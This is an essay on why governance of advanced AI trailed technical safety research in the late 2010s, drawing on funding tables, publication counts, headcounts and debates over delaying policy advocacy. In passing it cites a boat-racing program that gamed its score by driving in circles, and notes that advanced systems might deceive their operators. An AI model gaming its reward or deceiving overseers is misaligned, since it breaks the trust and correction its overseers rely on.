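# Why AI governance lagged behind technical AI safety research in the late 2010s

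## Who was working on the safety and governance of advanced AI between 2015 and 2019?

In the first half of the 2010s, artificial intelligence improved faster than many of its researchers had expected. On one popular image-recognition test, where people get about 5 percent of the answers wrong, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report. Over the same years, a few institutes, companies and donors took up the older questions of what would happen if machines matched or outdid people at most kinds of thinking, and how to prepare for it.

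Some people worked on how to build advanced AI that behaves as intended, and others on what governments, companies and international bodies should do about it. The technical work grew faster. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Brundage (2017) described dramatic growth in technical safety research over the preceding few years. He called policy and strategy just as important and relatively more neglected.

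### The vocabulary of the period

Advanced AI means AI at least as capable as people across most tasks. Nobody had built it in the 2010s, and writers used several names for it. The National Science and Technology Council used "General AI" for a notional system at least as capable as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks", in contrast to Narrow AI, which does one kind of job, such as translation or playing a strategy game. "Superintelligence" meant AI vastly better than people at everything important. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, preferred "transformative AI", which defines the technology by its effects. Dewey (2017), who ran its grants in this area, set the threshold at an impact comparable to the Industrial or Agricultural Revolution. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford, set a lower threshold of "radical changes in welfare, wealth,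 or power", partly because the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most observers.

Much of the early work on advanced AI involved estimating when it would arrive. Katja Grace and colleagues, including Dafoe, surveyed machine-learning researchers about this in 2016. Dafoe summarised the median answer as roughly a 10 percent chance of AI better than all humans at all tasks within a decade, and 25 percent within two decades. He also warned against relying on the numbers, since the respondents were experts in building AI and had no known record as forecasters.

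Technical AI safety is research on building AI systems that behave as intended, including when they are very capable. This is difficult even with small systems. One program that researchers trained to play a boat-racing game learned to score points by driving in circles, because the score they had told it to maximise did not match what they wanted. In 2017, a joint project of the companies OpenAI and DeepMind addressed this problem by replacing the hand-written score with human judgement. The program tries out some behaviours, a person judges which are better, and the program learns from those judgements what to aim for. OpenAI later used a descendant of this method to train ChatGPT. Dewey counted the 2017 work as "reward learning", one of two research areas that he wanted to fund. The other was reliability, which means making sure that a system trained in a narrow range of situations does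 not act quite differently in new ones.

In this period, "AI strategy" meant research on how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI, including large questions such as whether a few organisations or many should hold the technology. Dewey described a dilemma about whether AI research should be open: the fear that a small group will seize most of the world's influence is a reason to publish freely, while the fear that one hostile actor could do immense harm is a reason to keep research closed. He thought that this level of analysis was shallow and that somebody needed to work through the scenarios in detail. In a 2018 manuscript, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe did part of this work by building a formal model of the balance between attack and defence and asking how it shifts as investment in a conflict grows. GovAI, the AI governance group at Oxford, listed the manuscript among its work for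 that year.

AI governance means both the laws, institutions, norms and agreements that shape how people develop and use AI, and the study of them. As the name of a research field, it gradually absorbed "AI strategy". In 2018 Dafoe defined the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI, which is almost word for word what a colleague at Oxford had written about AI strategy a year earlier. Dafoe wrote that safety concerns the technical questions of building AI, while governance concerns the institutions and settings in which people build and use it, and that together they cover all the work that beneficial AI requires.

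He compared governance research to planning a city. Planners need to know the price and strength of steel, just as governance researchers need to know what AI can do and what it costs. Planners also need to understand what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might get in each other's way, which corresponds to the politics of AI among firms and states. Finally, somebody has to draw a master plan. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) is mostly about the politics. Ding compared China's AI strategy with the country's earlier science and technology plans, and built an index for measuring any country's AI potential. The field's scope has since become broader. *Advanced AI Governance*, a later literature review, includes the governance of "existing and future AI systems", provided the work helps the world manage the transition.

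A public-private partnership is a standing arrangement in which a government and companies share money, data, staff or decisions for a common purpose. One example was SPARC, through which the European Commission and Europe's robotics industry jointly planned and funded research on robots for factories, farms and hospitals from 2014 to 2020. The Partnership on AI was not a public-private partnership, despite its name, because technology companies founded it without any government.

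### Near-term and long-term concerns

Most people in AI policy in these years worked on systems already in use or close to it. They asked who should pay when a driverless car causes an accident, whether an algorithm treats one group of people worse than another, and what companies and the police may do with personal data. Concern about advanced AI starts instead with systems that can plan better than the people who run them, and can persuade or deceive those people. It is not obvious that people could correct such a system, and existing liability law would be of little help.

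Brundage distinguished short-term issues, which society was already grappling with, from long-term issues, which would arise only, or much more strongly, once AI was far more advanced. He estimated that less than 10 percent of work on AI policy specifically concerned highly capable future systems, and said that there was more work on driverless cars, drones and similar technologies, and that it was growing faster. His estimate was an insider's guess with no published count behind it, though nobody seems to have argued that the true share was high.

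AI ethics guidelines of the period also gave more attention to privacy, fairness and accountability than to artificial general intelligence. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 of the best-known sets of guidelines and found that privacy and fairness each appeared in 18 and accountability in 17. Hagendorff wrote that the guidelines did not discuss artificial general intelligence. This overstates the omission, since his sample included OpenAI's charter, which is about general AI from its first lines, and the White House report, which gives the subject about a page, but it is reasonably accurate about the guidelines' overall emphasis. Hagendorff thought the omission defensible because he considered the technology purely speculative.

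The two concerns also attracted different people. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, labelled the factions "presentists" and "futurists". The Future of Life Institute (2018) attributed the difference to motive, saying that people who care mainly about social justice are more likely to work on algorithmic bias, while those who care mainly about the long-term future are more likely to work on superintelligence. Relations were not always friendly. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, and some who did worry about advanced AI held that it mattered far more than any near-term problem. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, thought the separation was a mistake, because the policies and collaborations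 people set up for today's problems could affect how later ones turn out.

The split between near-term and long-term work was not very clean, according to Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They found that writers used those two terms for four separate things: how capable the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. These can vary independently. For example, software in use today might entrench inequality for generations. A field sorted into two camps tends to miss such cases, where a near-term technology has a long-term impact.

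The shorthand also led people to misunderstand what they disagreed about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in his book *Superintelligence* that superhuman AI could be dangerous. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, replied with survey data showing that experts did not expect such AI soon. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the exchange as really a disagreement about whether work on the risk was important and feasible yet.

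Of the four dimensions, only capability distinguishes advanced AI from other AI. The lag is therefore in governing very capable systems, whenever they arrive, and doesn't include policy for driverless cars, which has a separate history.

### The main actors

The people concerned with advanced AI were a small community. Dafoe thanked staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy in the acknowledgements to his agenda. Those organisations and a few others did much of the work on safety and governance in this period.

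The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, was the oldest of these organizations. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and in this period its staff worked mainly on the mathematics of how to keep a machine pursuing its makers' goals even if it becomes more intelligent than they are. They also followed US government policy on AI. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the White House report "very promising" because it recommended some investment in research on longer-term capabilities. Since 2024, MIRI has put policy and public communication ahead of technical work.

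Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including AI. Its governance group, led by Allan Dafoe, took the name Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018. According to GovAI's report for that year, its core team had five full-time researchers, and its research ranged from Chinese policy to the malicious use of AI. GovAI became an independent non-profit in 2021, and Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

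The physicist Max Tegmark and others started the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, in 2014. It mostly brought AI researchers together, organising open letters and conferences where they could discuss long-run risks without embarrassment. It also gave research grants.

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, aimed to build general AI and also had a safety team. Brundage thought it was probably the largest group in the Western world working towards general AI. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with another of its laboratories to form Google DeepMind.

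OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Its stated purpose was to make sure that general AI benefits everyone. It had both safety and policy staff. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm.

Open Philanthropy, which has called itself Coefficient Giving since 2025, paid for much of this activity. Its grantees included MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI and university laboratories in Berkeley and Montreal. The way to build the technical field was fairly clear, since universities already trained machine-learning researchers and a funder could support professors and students who wanted to work on safety. On strategy, Dewey admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". He knew of no academic discipline whose members already combined geopolitics, the history of technology and a working knowledge of AI.

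Jason Matheny, who had run a research agency for the US intelligence services, founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington in 2019 to give policymakers analysis of AI and other new technologies. Open Philanthropy was its main early funder. CSET drew on the same pool of people as GovAI. Carrick Flynn, GovAI's founding assistant director, became a research fellow at CSET, according to his Brookings author page.

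Organisations on the edges of this group included two research centres at Cambridge University, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and programmes at Harvard's Belfer Center and the Center for a New American Security. Brundage listed eight places where someone could do serious research on long-term AI policy, and called the list nearly comprehensive. Three of the eight were laboratories that were building AI.

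### Timeline, 2014 to 2020

- July 2014: Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI far more capable than people.
- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute releases an open letter calling for research on safe and beneficial AI.
- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce OpenAI.
- June 2016: Researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical research agenda.
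- September 2016: Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announce the Partnership on AI.
- October 2016: The White House publishes *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.
- January 2017: Participants in a Future of Life Institute conference at Asilomar, California, agree on 23 principles for AI.
- July 2017: China's State Council issues its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.
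- August 2018: GovAI publishes Dafoe's research agenda for AI governance.
- Early 2019: Georgetown University launches the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.
- May 2019: The members of the OECD, a body of mostly rich democracies, and six other countries adopt principles on AI.
- June 2020: Canada, France and 13 other founding members launch the Global Partnership on AI.

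## How large was the gap, and how was it measured?

The claim that governance fell behind technical safety rests largely on one set of spending figures from early 2017. A study of published papers and the few headcounts that organisations gave also support it. All of this evidence has faults, and the size of the gap depends a good deal on how the work is categorised.

### Spending from 2014 to 2017

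Sebastian Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked on existential risk from superintelligence, meaning the risk that it kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He reported the totals in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a guest post dated 20 February 2017 for AI Impacts, a small project that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive. He tried to count money in the year people did the work, rather than the year a donor announced a grant. The figures below are in millions of US dollars, and the totals include small amounts for ethics, public outreach and training in rational thinking.

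| Year | Technical AI safety | AI strategy | Total | Strategy as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.75 | 46% |
| 2015 | 2.35 | 0.93 | 3.28 | 28% |
| 2016 | 4.66 | 1.50 | 6.56 | 23% |
| 2017 (forecast) | 5.66 | 2.14 | 9.09 | 24% |

Between 2014 and 2016, technical spending grew about 4.9 times and strategy spending about 1.9 times, so strategy's share of the total halved. Farquhar attributed this to the lack of a clear path into non-technical work.

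Most of the fall in strategy's share happened in 2015. MIRI's budget rose that year from $0.95 million to $1.65 million, and companies began paying for safety researchers, while strategy spending rose by only $0.13 million. In 2016 strategy and technical work grew at more similar rates, and for 2017 Farquhar expected strategy to grow faster, by 43 percent compared with 21 percent for technical work. The dollar gap still widened, from $0.15 million in 2014 to $3.16 million in 2016 and a forecast $3.52 million in 2017.

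Farquhar assumed that a company spent $300,000 a year on each safety researcher. At that rate, the 2016 strategy budget would have paid for only five people.

The technical money was also spread more widely. In 2016 it went to non-profits ($1.84 million, all of it to MIRI), companies ($1.60 million) and universities ($1.22 million). The university money came mostly from the Future of Life Institute, which had funded about twenty projects at places such as Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State. The Future of Humanity Institute and its offshoot, the Strategic AI Research Centre, accounted for all strategy spending in 2014 and 2015 and 80 percent of it in 2016. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded the offshoot through the Future of Life Institute. Farquhar called the Oxford operation the only large-scale AI strategy centre.

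### How far the figures can be trusted

Farquhar's text and table are inconsistent in places. He wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20 percent in 2016, but his table shows them growing 61 percent, from $0.93 million to $1.50 million. The spreadsheet he published alongside supports the table, since its ten strategy entries add up to exactly $1.50 million. The 20 percent figure may be left over from an earlier draft. It makes strategy look nearly stagnant in a year when it grew quite fast, though still more slowly than technical work, which doubled.

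He also gave two totals for 2017, $9.09 million in the table and $10.5 million in the text. His charts included a $1 million allowance for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation whose 2017 budget he did not yet know, but his table left it out. That leaves about $0.4 million of the difference unexplained. The table's figures for ethics and outreach also appear to be swapped, since the spreadsheet's ethics entries for 2017 add up to $1.10 million, the table's figure for outreach. And although he wrote of more than 50 organisations with safety programmes, the spreadsheet has 45 entries from about 33 organisations. None of these discrepancies affects the technical and strategy figures for 2014 to 2016.

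A bigger problem is that those figures rest on guesses. No company published its safety spending, so Farquhar estimated how many researchers each one had, from conversations with some of them and with outsiders, and multiplied by $300,000. This gave $1 million for DeepMind in 2016, equal to more than three people working all year, although he noted that most of its safety team had joined at the very end of the year. Several of the companies' hires had come from MIRI and the Oxford institute, where they cost far less. He thought a lightly funded researcher who moved from a non-profit to OpenAI would cost about ten times as much in his figures, without necessarily getting ten times as much done. Without companies, technical spending grew 3.2 times between 2014 and 2016 instead of 4.9, and strategy's share fell to 30 percent instead of 23.

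The 2014 figure for strategy is just as uncertain. It is a single number, $0.80 million for the Future of Humanity Institute, and the spreadsheet lists its source as "Conversation". The institute also worked on subjects other than AI and did a little technical work, so not all of that money can have gone to AI strategy. If only half of the institute's own budget did in both years, strategy's share falls from 30 percent to 19 percent, and strategy grows 2.9 times. If we also leave out the companies, technical work grew 3.2 times, only slightly more than strategy.

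That combination is deliberately harsh, since the company researchers did real safety work. Technical spending is still higher under every variation, which is some reason to believe that the direction of the gap is right. The size of the gap is much less certain than a table with two decimal places suggests.

Farquhar's strategy category also included some work that had little to do with governing advanced AI, such as a Michigan project on AI threats to the financial system and a Cornell project on computational complexity. Removing these two and a Harvard project on designing rules for interacting AI systems lowers the 2016 figure by only $0.15 million.

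More important, Farquhar deliberately excluded policy work on AI already in use and mainstream computer science on subjects such as verification, which means proving that a program does what its designers specified. He remarked that many people from outside the safety community were moving into near-term policy, though they had produced relatively little. Brundage guessed that less than a tenth of AI policy work concerned highly capable systems. If spending on that long-term work was $1.5 million in 2016, total spending on AI policy was more than $15 million, about three times what Farquhar's technical researchers spent. This estimate combines two guesses, and a fair comparison would also have to add mainstream computer science to the technical side. Still, it shows that the gap existed inside one small community, and that people who counted all AI policy work could reasonably have seen no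 shortage.

Farquhar's forecast for 2017 was out of date almost immediately. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, more than three times the forecast for the whole field that year, although the grant was general support for a laboratory that mostly worked on making AI more capable. Large sums reached governance soon after. GovAI reported in 2018 that Open Philanthropy had awarded £13.3 million to its parent, the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to the new Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. That was about $11 million a year, five times the 2017 forecast for all strategy work, though the center's remit covered new technologies in general. By 2019, funding for governance was therefore probably much easier to find than one would expect from Farquhar's figures.

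### Published papers

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications rather than funding. They divided the field into technical safety, ethics and policy, and searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019. For each topic they wrote a search query, checked a sample of the results in Scopus, and adjusted the query until about 90 percent of the results were on topic. They then ran the same queries in all three databases and collected the data in January 2020.

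The researchers found that the number of papers on AI ethics had risen steadily since 2003 and steeply since 2010. Technical safety research was also growing strongly, driven mainly by work on interpretability, which tries to explain how an AI system arrives at its outputs. There was no significant amount of work on AI policy before 2018, but it grew strongly over the next two years. There were so few policy papers that the researchers saw no point in ranking the journals that published them, though they had done so for technical safety and ethics.

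The search queries make this weaker evidence of the lag than it first appears. The policy query contained only two phrases, "AI policy" and "AI governance", so a paper on liability for driverless cars or on a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have counted unless it used one of them. "AI governance" was only then catching on as the name of a field, so part of the jump in 2018 probably reflects a change in vocabulary. Papers that mentioned AI together with "existential risk", or superintelligence together with risk, were counted under ethics, so that category must have included a good deal of what Farquhar would have called strategy.

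The technical queries were much broader than the policy ones. Any paper that contained "artificial intelligence" and either "interpretable" or "interpretability" counted as interpretability research. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical safety papers of any journal, with 249. Much of this work was ordinary machine learning for medicine, transport or robotics. Few papers covered the topics closest to advanced AI, such as interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a running system) and reward hacking (the kind of failure seen in the boat-racing program that drove in circles). The study compares a very broad definition of technical safety with a very narrow definition of policy, so it is weak evidence about the balance between technical and governance work on advanced AI.

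The 90 percent check shows that most of the papers found were relevant, but it does not measure how many relevant papers the queries missed. Nearly 88 percent of the documents were conference papers or journal articles, whereas some of the main governance work of 2018, including Dafoe's research agenda and Ding's study of China, came out as institute reports. Juric and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem on the technical side, where a lot of interesting work appeared only on blogs or preprint sites and MIRI had decided to keep most of its research private.

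Juric and colleagues also reported a "severe lack of concrete AI policy suggestions". Their method could not have established this, since they counted papers and, by their own account, did not read all of them, but people working in the field said much the same. In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, Wiblin (2017) asked Brundage what progress AI strategy had made in the previous couple of years. Brundage named a mathematical model of an AI arms race, the Asilomar principles, and an Oxford paper on what good policy for superintelligence would need to achieve. He said the field was still at the stage of high-level principles and had nothing "super actionable" yet.

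Brundage compared AI policy in 2017 with technical safety a few years earlier, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had given people a vocabulary for the problem but researchers did not yet have concrete agendas. This comparison suggests measuring the lag in time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out a technical research agenda in June 2016, and Dafoe's governance agenda followed in August 2018. On that basis, governance was about two years behind, or about four if we start from the narrower technical agenda that MIRI was already following in 2014.

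### Headcounts

Farquhar also estimated how many people did technical safety research at the end of 2016. MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had three or four full-time researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps two between them. That makes about a dozen at the four main groups, not counting academics who worked on safety with grants from the Future of Life Institute.

The best comparison on the governance side is the Oxford group. According to GovAI (2019), it grew from five full-time researchers in 2018 to seven by the end of 2019, when it also had 16 affiliates and collaborators. The leading group in AI governance was therefore about as large in 2019 as MIRI's research staff had been in 2016. Oxford had accounted for so much of the spending on strategy that the group's size is a reasonable guide to the specialist field before the centre in Washington opened in 2019, although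 it leaves out other people at the Future of Humanity Institute who worked on strategy.

When GovAI offered its first summer fellowships in 2019, more than 250 people applied and it accepted five. By the end of the decade, the field's low headcount was evidently not due to a lack of interest.

All these numbers describe a very small field. In an undated profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, Wiblin wrote that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on it directly. With so few people, a few hires or one new centre could considerably change the balance between technical and governance work.

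### The balance since 2022

The field has since grown more than tenfold. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised the 80,000 Hours estimate from 300 people to 400. The most detailed recent count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), dates from September 2025 and was later revised. It lists 604 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, which includes governance, policy research and advocacy. For 2022, McAleese had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical. On these estimates, the ratio of technical to non-technical staff fell from three to one in 2022 to 1.2 to one in 2025.

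Non-technical work now makes up 45 percent of total headcount, almost exactly the share of money that strategy had in Farquhar's figures for 2014. The match is mostly a coincidence, because headcount and money are different measures and non-technical work is a wider category than strategy.

Much of the growth has come from institutions that did not exist in the 2010s. An earlier version of McAleese's count lists 489 non-technical staff by organisation, and about 40 percent of them worked at organisations founded in 2023 or later. The largest was the European AI Office, set up in 2024, with 50 people, compared with 40 at GovAI. The European AI Office and the British and American government institutes for testing advanced AI together accounted for 85 of the 489, so governments now employ some of the staff the field lacked in the 2010s.

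To estimate these numbers, McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess. Readers found both overcounts and undercounts. One who worked at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the governance of very capable AI. The governance list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which deal mainly with AI already in use. For technical safety, another reader thought that Google DeepMind's team had at least 40 people, where McAleese had 30, and an academic pointed out that the count left out university researchers who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation.

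Some of the apparent growth in the comparison with 2022 comes from better searching, because McAleese found more organisations for the newer count. This probably affects both categories, and there is no obvious way to tell which it affects more.

McAleese's graphs, which go back to 2010, are unreliable for the late 2010s because he assumed that every organisation had always had its current number of staff. Under that assumption, the organisations in the earlier version would have had 212 non-technical and 134 technical staff in 2019, the reverse of the gap that Farquhar and Brundage described. GovAI alone would have had 40 people, but it actually had seven researchers. After a reader who was around at the time recalled no more than 30 technical researchers in 2015, McAleese accepted that his figure of about 50 was too high.

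Even so, the gap has very probably narrowed since 2022. If only half of the 500 non-technical staff really worked on advanced AI, the ratio in 2025 would be 2.4 to one, still lower than in 2022. Doubling the technical count to allow for people it missed gives the same ratio, but making both corrections would raise it well above three to one. Google Scholar profiles also suggest that the gap narrowed. McAleese found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest there in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, while his estimate of technical staff only doubled.

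## Why did people worried about advanced AI hold back from policy?

In 2016 and 2017, several of the people who built AI governance as a field advised newcomers not to push for laws yet. Their advice appeared in careers guides, forum posts and a funder's published plans. Many of their readers belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Roughly, the advisers thought that nobody knew what to ask governments for, that early mistakes would be hard to undo, that AI researchers might turn hostile, and that there were too few people to do the work.

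### Tangled questions

Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had recruited staff for the institute for over a year, made the fullest case for waiting. In September 2017, he argued in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that the work of putting AI policy into practice was "mostly stalled" and would stay that way until research on strategy advanced.

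Flynn argued that the work had to happen in a particular order. Strategy starts with large, poorly defined questions, such as how arms races develop or how open AI research should be. Somebody has to break these into smaller questions that economists, lawyers and political scientists can study with their usual methods. Their answers should show what outcome to aim for, and only then do people in governments, companies and campaign groups know what to push for. Flynn called breaking down the questions "disentanglement research", a term he coined for the essay, and he thought the shortage of people who could do it delayed the rest of the work.

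Ben Garfinkel supplied an example for the essay's endnotes. AI might improve steadily, as industrial machinery did during the Industrial Revolution, or jump from roughly its 2017 level to better than people at nearly everything, or, more likely, do something in between. Until researchers had classified these scenarios well, Garfinkel wrote, nobody could clearly say that a policy would help in two of them but not in a third.

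Flynn listed some policy questions that he considered undecided: whether a country should have a national AI laboratory, whether governments should spend more on AI research, and how they should regulate autonomous weapons. He also listed whether developers should face strict liability for accidents, which would make them pay for harm even if they had been careful. He didn't work through any of these questions, but the answers could depend on the scenario. For example, a national laboratory might bring advanced AI under public control, or it might convince rival governments that they were in a race.

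Flynn also concluded that ordinary political instincts and rules of thumb from other areas of policy might not carry over to AI. He drew this conclusion after hearing thoughtful people argue that openness, antitrust law and even campaigns against autonomous weapons might do harm, and that invasive surveillance and a more concentrated industry might do good. He found these views very counterintuitive, and the people raising them were exploring possibilities and did not hold them strongly.

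That left him with three recommendations for governments: fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, joint research projects between governments, located in fairly neutral countries. Brundage, who commented on a draft, was unsure about the fourth because he thought a big new project might create new ways for information to leak and make AI more political than it needed to be. Governments could instead give money or computer hardware to existing developers who opened themselves to inspection.

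This exchange partly supports Flynn, since two people who agreed on avoiding an arms race could not agree on how to start. But Brundage needed only a few sentences to propose a fairly specific alternative, and he could already name some of its advantages and drawbacks. They lacked confidence in any one proposal, and they could have gained some by publishing several for others to criticise.

Readers of the essay had trouble with its central idea, "disentanglement". One searched for the word on the websites of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, found nothing, and asked for three examples. Someone replied to a similar question by comparing the skill to good analytic philosophy and to Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy. Flynn said that he had tried this kind of research and failed, and that he had no idea how people who were good at it did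 it. The only way he knew to identify them was to look for people who had already succeeded. Because other work in the field was supposed to wait for a skill that nobody could teach or test for, the delay could be long.

Another reader doubted that this was the right skill. AI strategy depends on governments and companies, and people may learn more about such complicated organisations by working in them than by theorising. The reader suggested that if ten smart effective altruists drew up a logically complete set of hypotheses about the medical establishment, somebody with years of experience in medicine could refute them in minutes. If government is similar, staying out of policy deprived the field of the knowledge it most needed.

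Flynn did want people to take government jobs while they waited, so he and this reader would have given similar careers advice. But he didn't want them to promote particular policies yet. Jade Leung, who also commented on a draft, noticed that his scheme went straight from strategy to implementation and left out research on policy tools. This seems like a real omission, because researchers can study how inspections would work, or who would pay under a liability rule, without first settling how AI will develop.

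### Mistakes that would be hard to undo

Tangled questions alone would not have justified waiting, because governments often act under uncertainty. But Flynn also claimed that early choices tend to be hard to reverse. People who have just lobbied successfully for a law will struggle to get the opposite law passed, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. If a wrong move could do lasting damage and better information was on the way, it made sense to wait.

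Flynn said that the community widely agreed on this. He thanked twelve people for comments, including Dafoe, Brundage and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, but warned readers not to assume that they agreed with him.

Brundage shared the worry about arms races. He wrote in his careers guide that promoting the idea that AI offers an advantage over rivals, without saying enough about cooperation, could make a race more likely. He told Wiblin that he was wary of rushing to have governments lead on the long-term issues if that would only intensify the race. He also thought that research was more valuable than advocacy for the time being, because there were few good proposals to advocate.

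The same guide gave three reasons the research was urgent: solutions could take a long time to put into practice, some questions are easier to deal with while AI is less advanced and fewer people have fixed views or interests, and nobody could rule out sudden advances. Brundage used these points to recruit researchers, but they are also reasons to start work on legislation early, since laws usually take a long time to pass and enforce.

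A reader who claimed inside knowledge of Washington wrote the most detailed reply to Flynn. The reader agreed that early choices are hard to reverse, but thought this was a reason to get involved sooner. If the strategists waited, other groups, most of them less careful, would get their preferred policies adopted, and the result would be "less considered policy" rather than no policy. China had published its national AI plan two months earlier, a prominent Washington think tank was hiring for a new AI programme, and Vladimir Putin had just spoken about the strategic importance of AI. The reader also argued that advisers who gain influence early tend to keep it, so people who stayed away would find it harder to get a hearing later, even if the laws were easy to change.

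The reader also thought that starting early would give supporters and critics years to work on a published proposal before it became law. People could learn from small mistakes, too, if they made them while mistakes still did little harm and could be reversed. The reader conceded that it might be hard to tell in advance which mistakes were reversible, and suggested research on that question.

Another reader pointed out that the opportunity to act effectively in some areas might last only one to five years, which could be too short for disentanglement to finish, and doubted that it ever would. To this reader, trying to foresee every flaw in a policy seemed a bit like trying to foresee every flaw in the design of an AI system, except that people are more likely to get a chance to correct a policy. It might be better to start with some policy, see what happens and adjust it.

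The replies are more convincing on this point than Flynn's essay. Waiting keeps options open only if other people don't close them in the meantime. Flynn wrote mostly as if the risk of locking in a bad direction came from his own community, but governments were already making their own plans. His fear of starting a race was reasonable, though, and the Washington reader shared it. They disagreed about whether speaking up would make a race more or less likely. The reader wanted to introduce AI to officials as a safety problem before somebody else introduced it as a source of military advantage.

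### Winning over AI researchers first

Open Philanthropy worried about how AI researchers would react. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016) explained why the organization planned to make the subject a priority and why it would be careful about funding policy work. He thought regulating AI then would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because existing systems did a lot of good and posed few risks, and regulation might slow them down or drive research underground or abroad.

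He also worried that his own grants could lead to premature regulation. If Open Philanthropy paid people to think and talk about the misuse of AI, they would have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible. He thought newspapers had already exaggerated the risks. Many AI researchers opposed regulation and might become hostile to any discussion of risk that they thought would lead to it.

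Technical safety research was especially vulnerable to resentment among machine learning researchers because it depended on them to do the work. Karnofsky wanted leading figures in the field to play major roles in it. They had less to contribute to a campaign for legislation and more reason to resent one, so policy work competed with technical research for their goodwill as well as for money.

According to a stricter version of the argument, which circulated among donors to AI safety in late 2017, taking the case for policy to the general public would probably do more harm than good. Experts advise and lobby governments on technical policy, so no useful policy on advanced AI would pass until top machine-learning researchers agreed it was needed. Pushing for policy before then would make agreement less likely, because researchers would see the campaigners as ignorant opponents of technology,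 like opponents of genetically modified food, and the two sides would become as polarised as those in the climate change debate. Researchers who came to see safety rules as a burden to evade would also be harder to persuade to take extra precautions voluntarily. Proponents acknowledged nuclear power as an exception, since scientists were fairly happy with its strict regulation, but many of the people who first raised the alarm about it were scientists themselves.

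Karnofsky's inquiries suggested that researchers were less hostile than people feared. His team asked 35 AI and machine-learning researchers to talk, deliberately including likely critics, and had spoken to 25 by the time he wrote. About three-quarters of these conversations were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, and most people seemed broadly supportive, though few had thought much about the subject. This evidence is limited because some prominent researchers whom the team expected to be very sceptical declined to talk. The conversations were also about a donor's plans to reduce risk, and a proposal for regulation might have met much more opposition.

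Brundage doubted that staying quiet would protect the field's reputation. When Wiblin asked whether clumsy work could discredit AI safety, Brundage agreed that it could, but said there would be "Terminator pictures" and dismissive critics whatever anyone did. He also thought that not acting carried risks.

Requiring experts to agree before making policy also comes close to giving AI companies a veto, because many leading researchers work for companies that regulation would constrain. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, with duties for the makers of the most capable models, while some of the best-known researchers were warning of extinction and others were ridiculing the idea. The prediction that no policy would pass without consensus was therefore wrong, at least in Europe, though people still argue about how useful the Act is.

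Karnofsky was still interested in funding institutions that could analyse, credibly and in public, whether and when governments should regulate AI, even if they only made the case against regulation for the foreseeable future. He wanted such institutions partly because he worried about premature regulation and thought governments might already be about to intervene.

### Too few people

Open Philanthropy, at least, was constrained more by senior staff time than by money, Karnofsky wrote in 2016. He also saw few grants in this area that were ready to make without a lot of work. His *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* reported that the organisation had focused that year on giving more money away instead of hiring, and that its team had grown little. His next annual review, *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, counted well over $100 million in recommended grants across all causes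 and listed advanced AI among the main causes. By then Open Philanthropy had made hiring "a particularly high priority" for the coming year.

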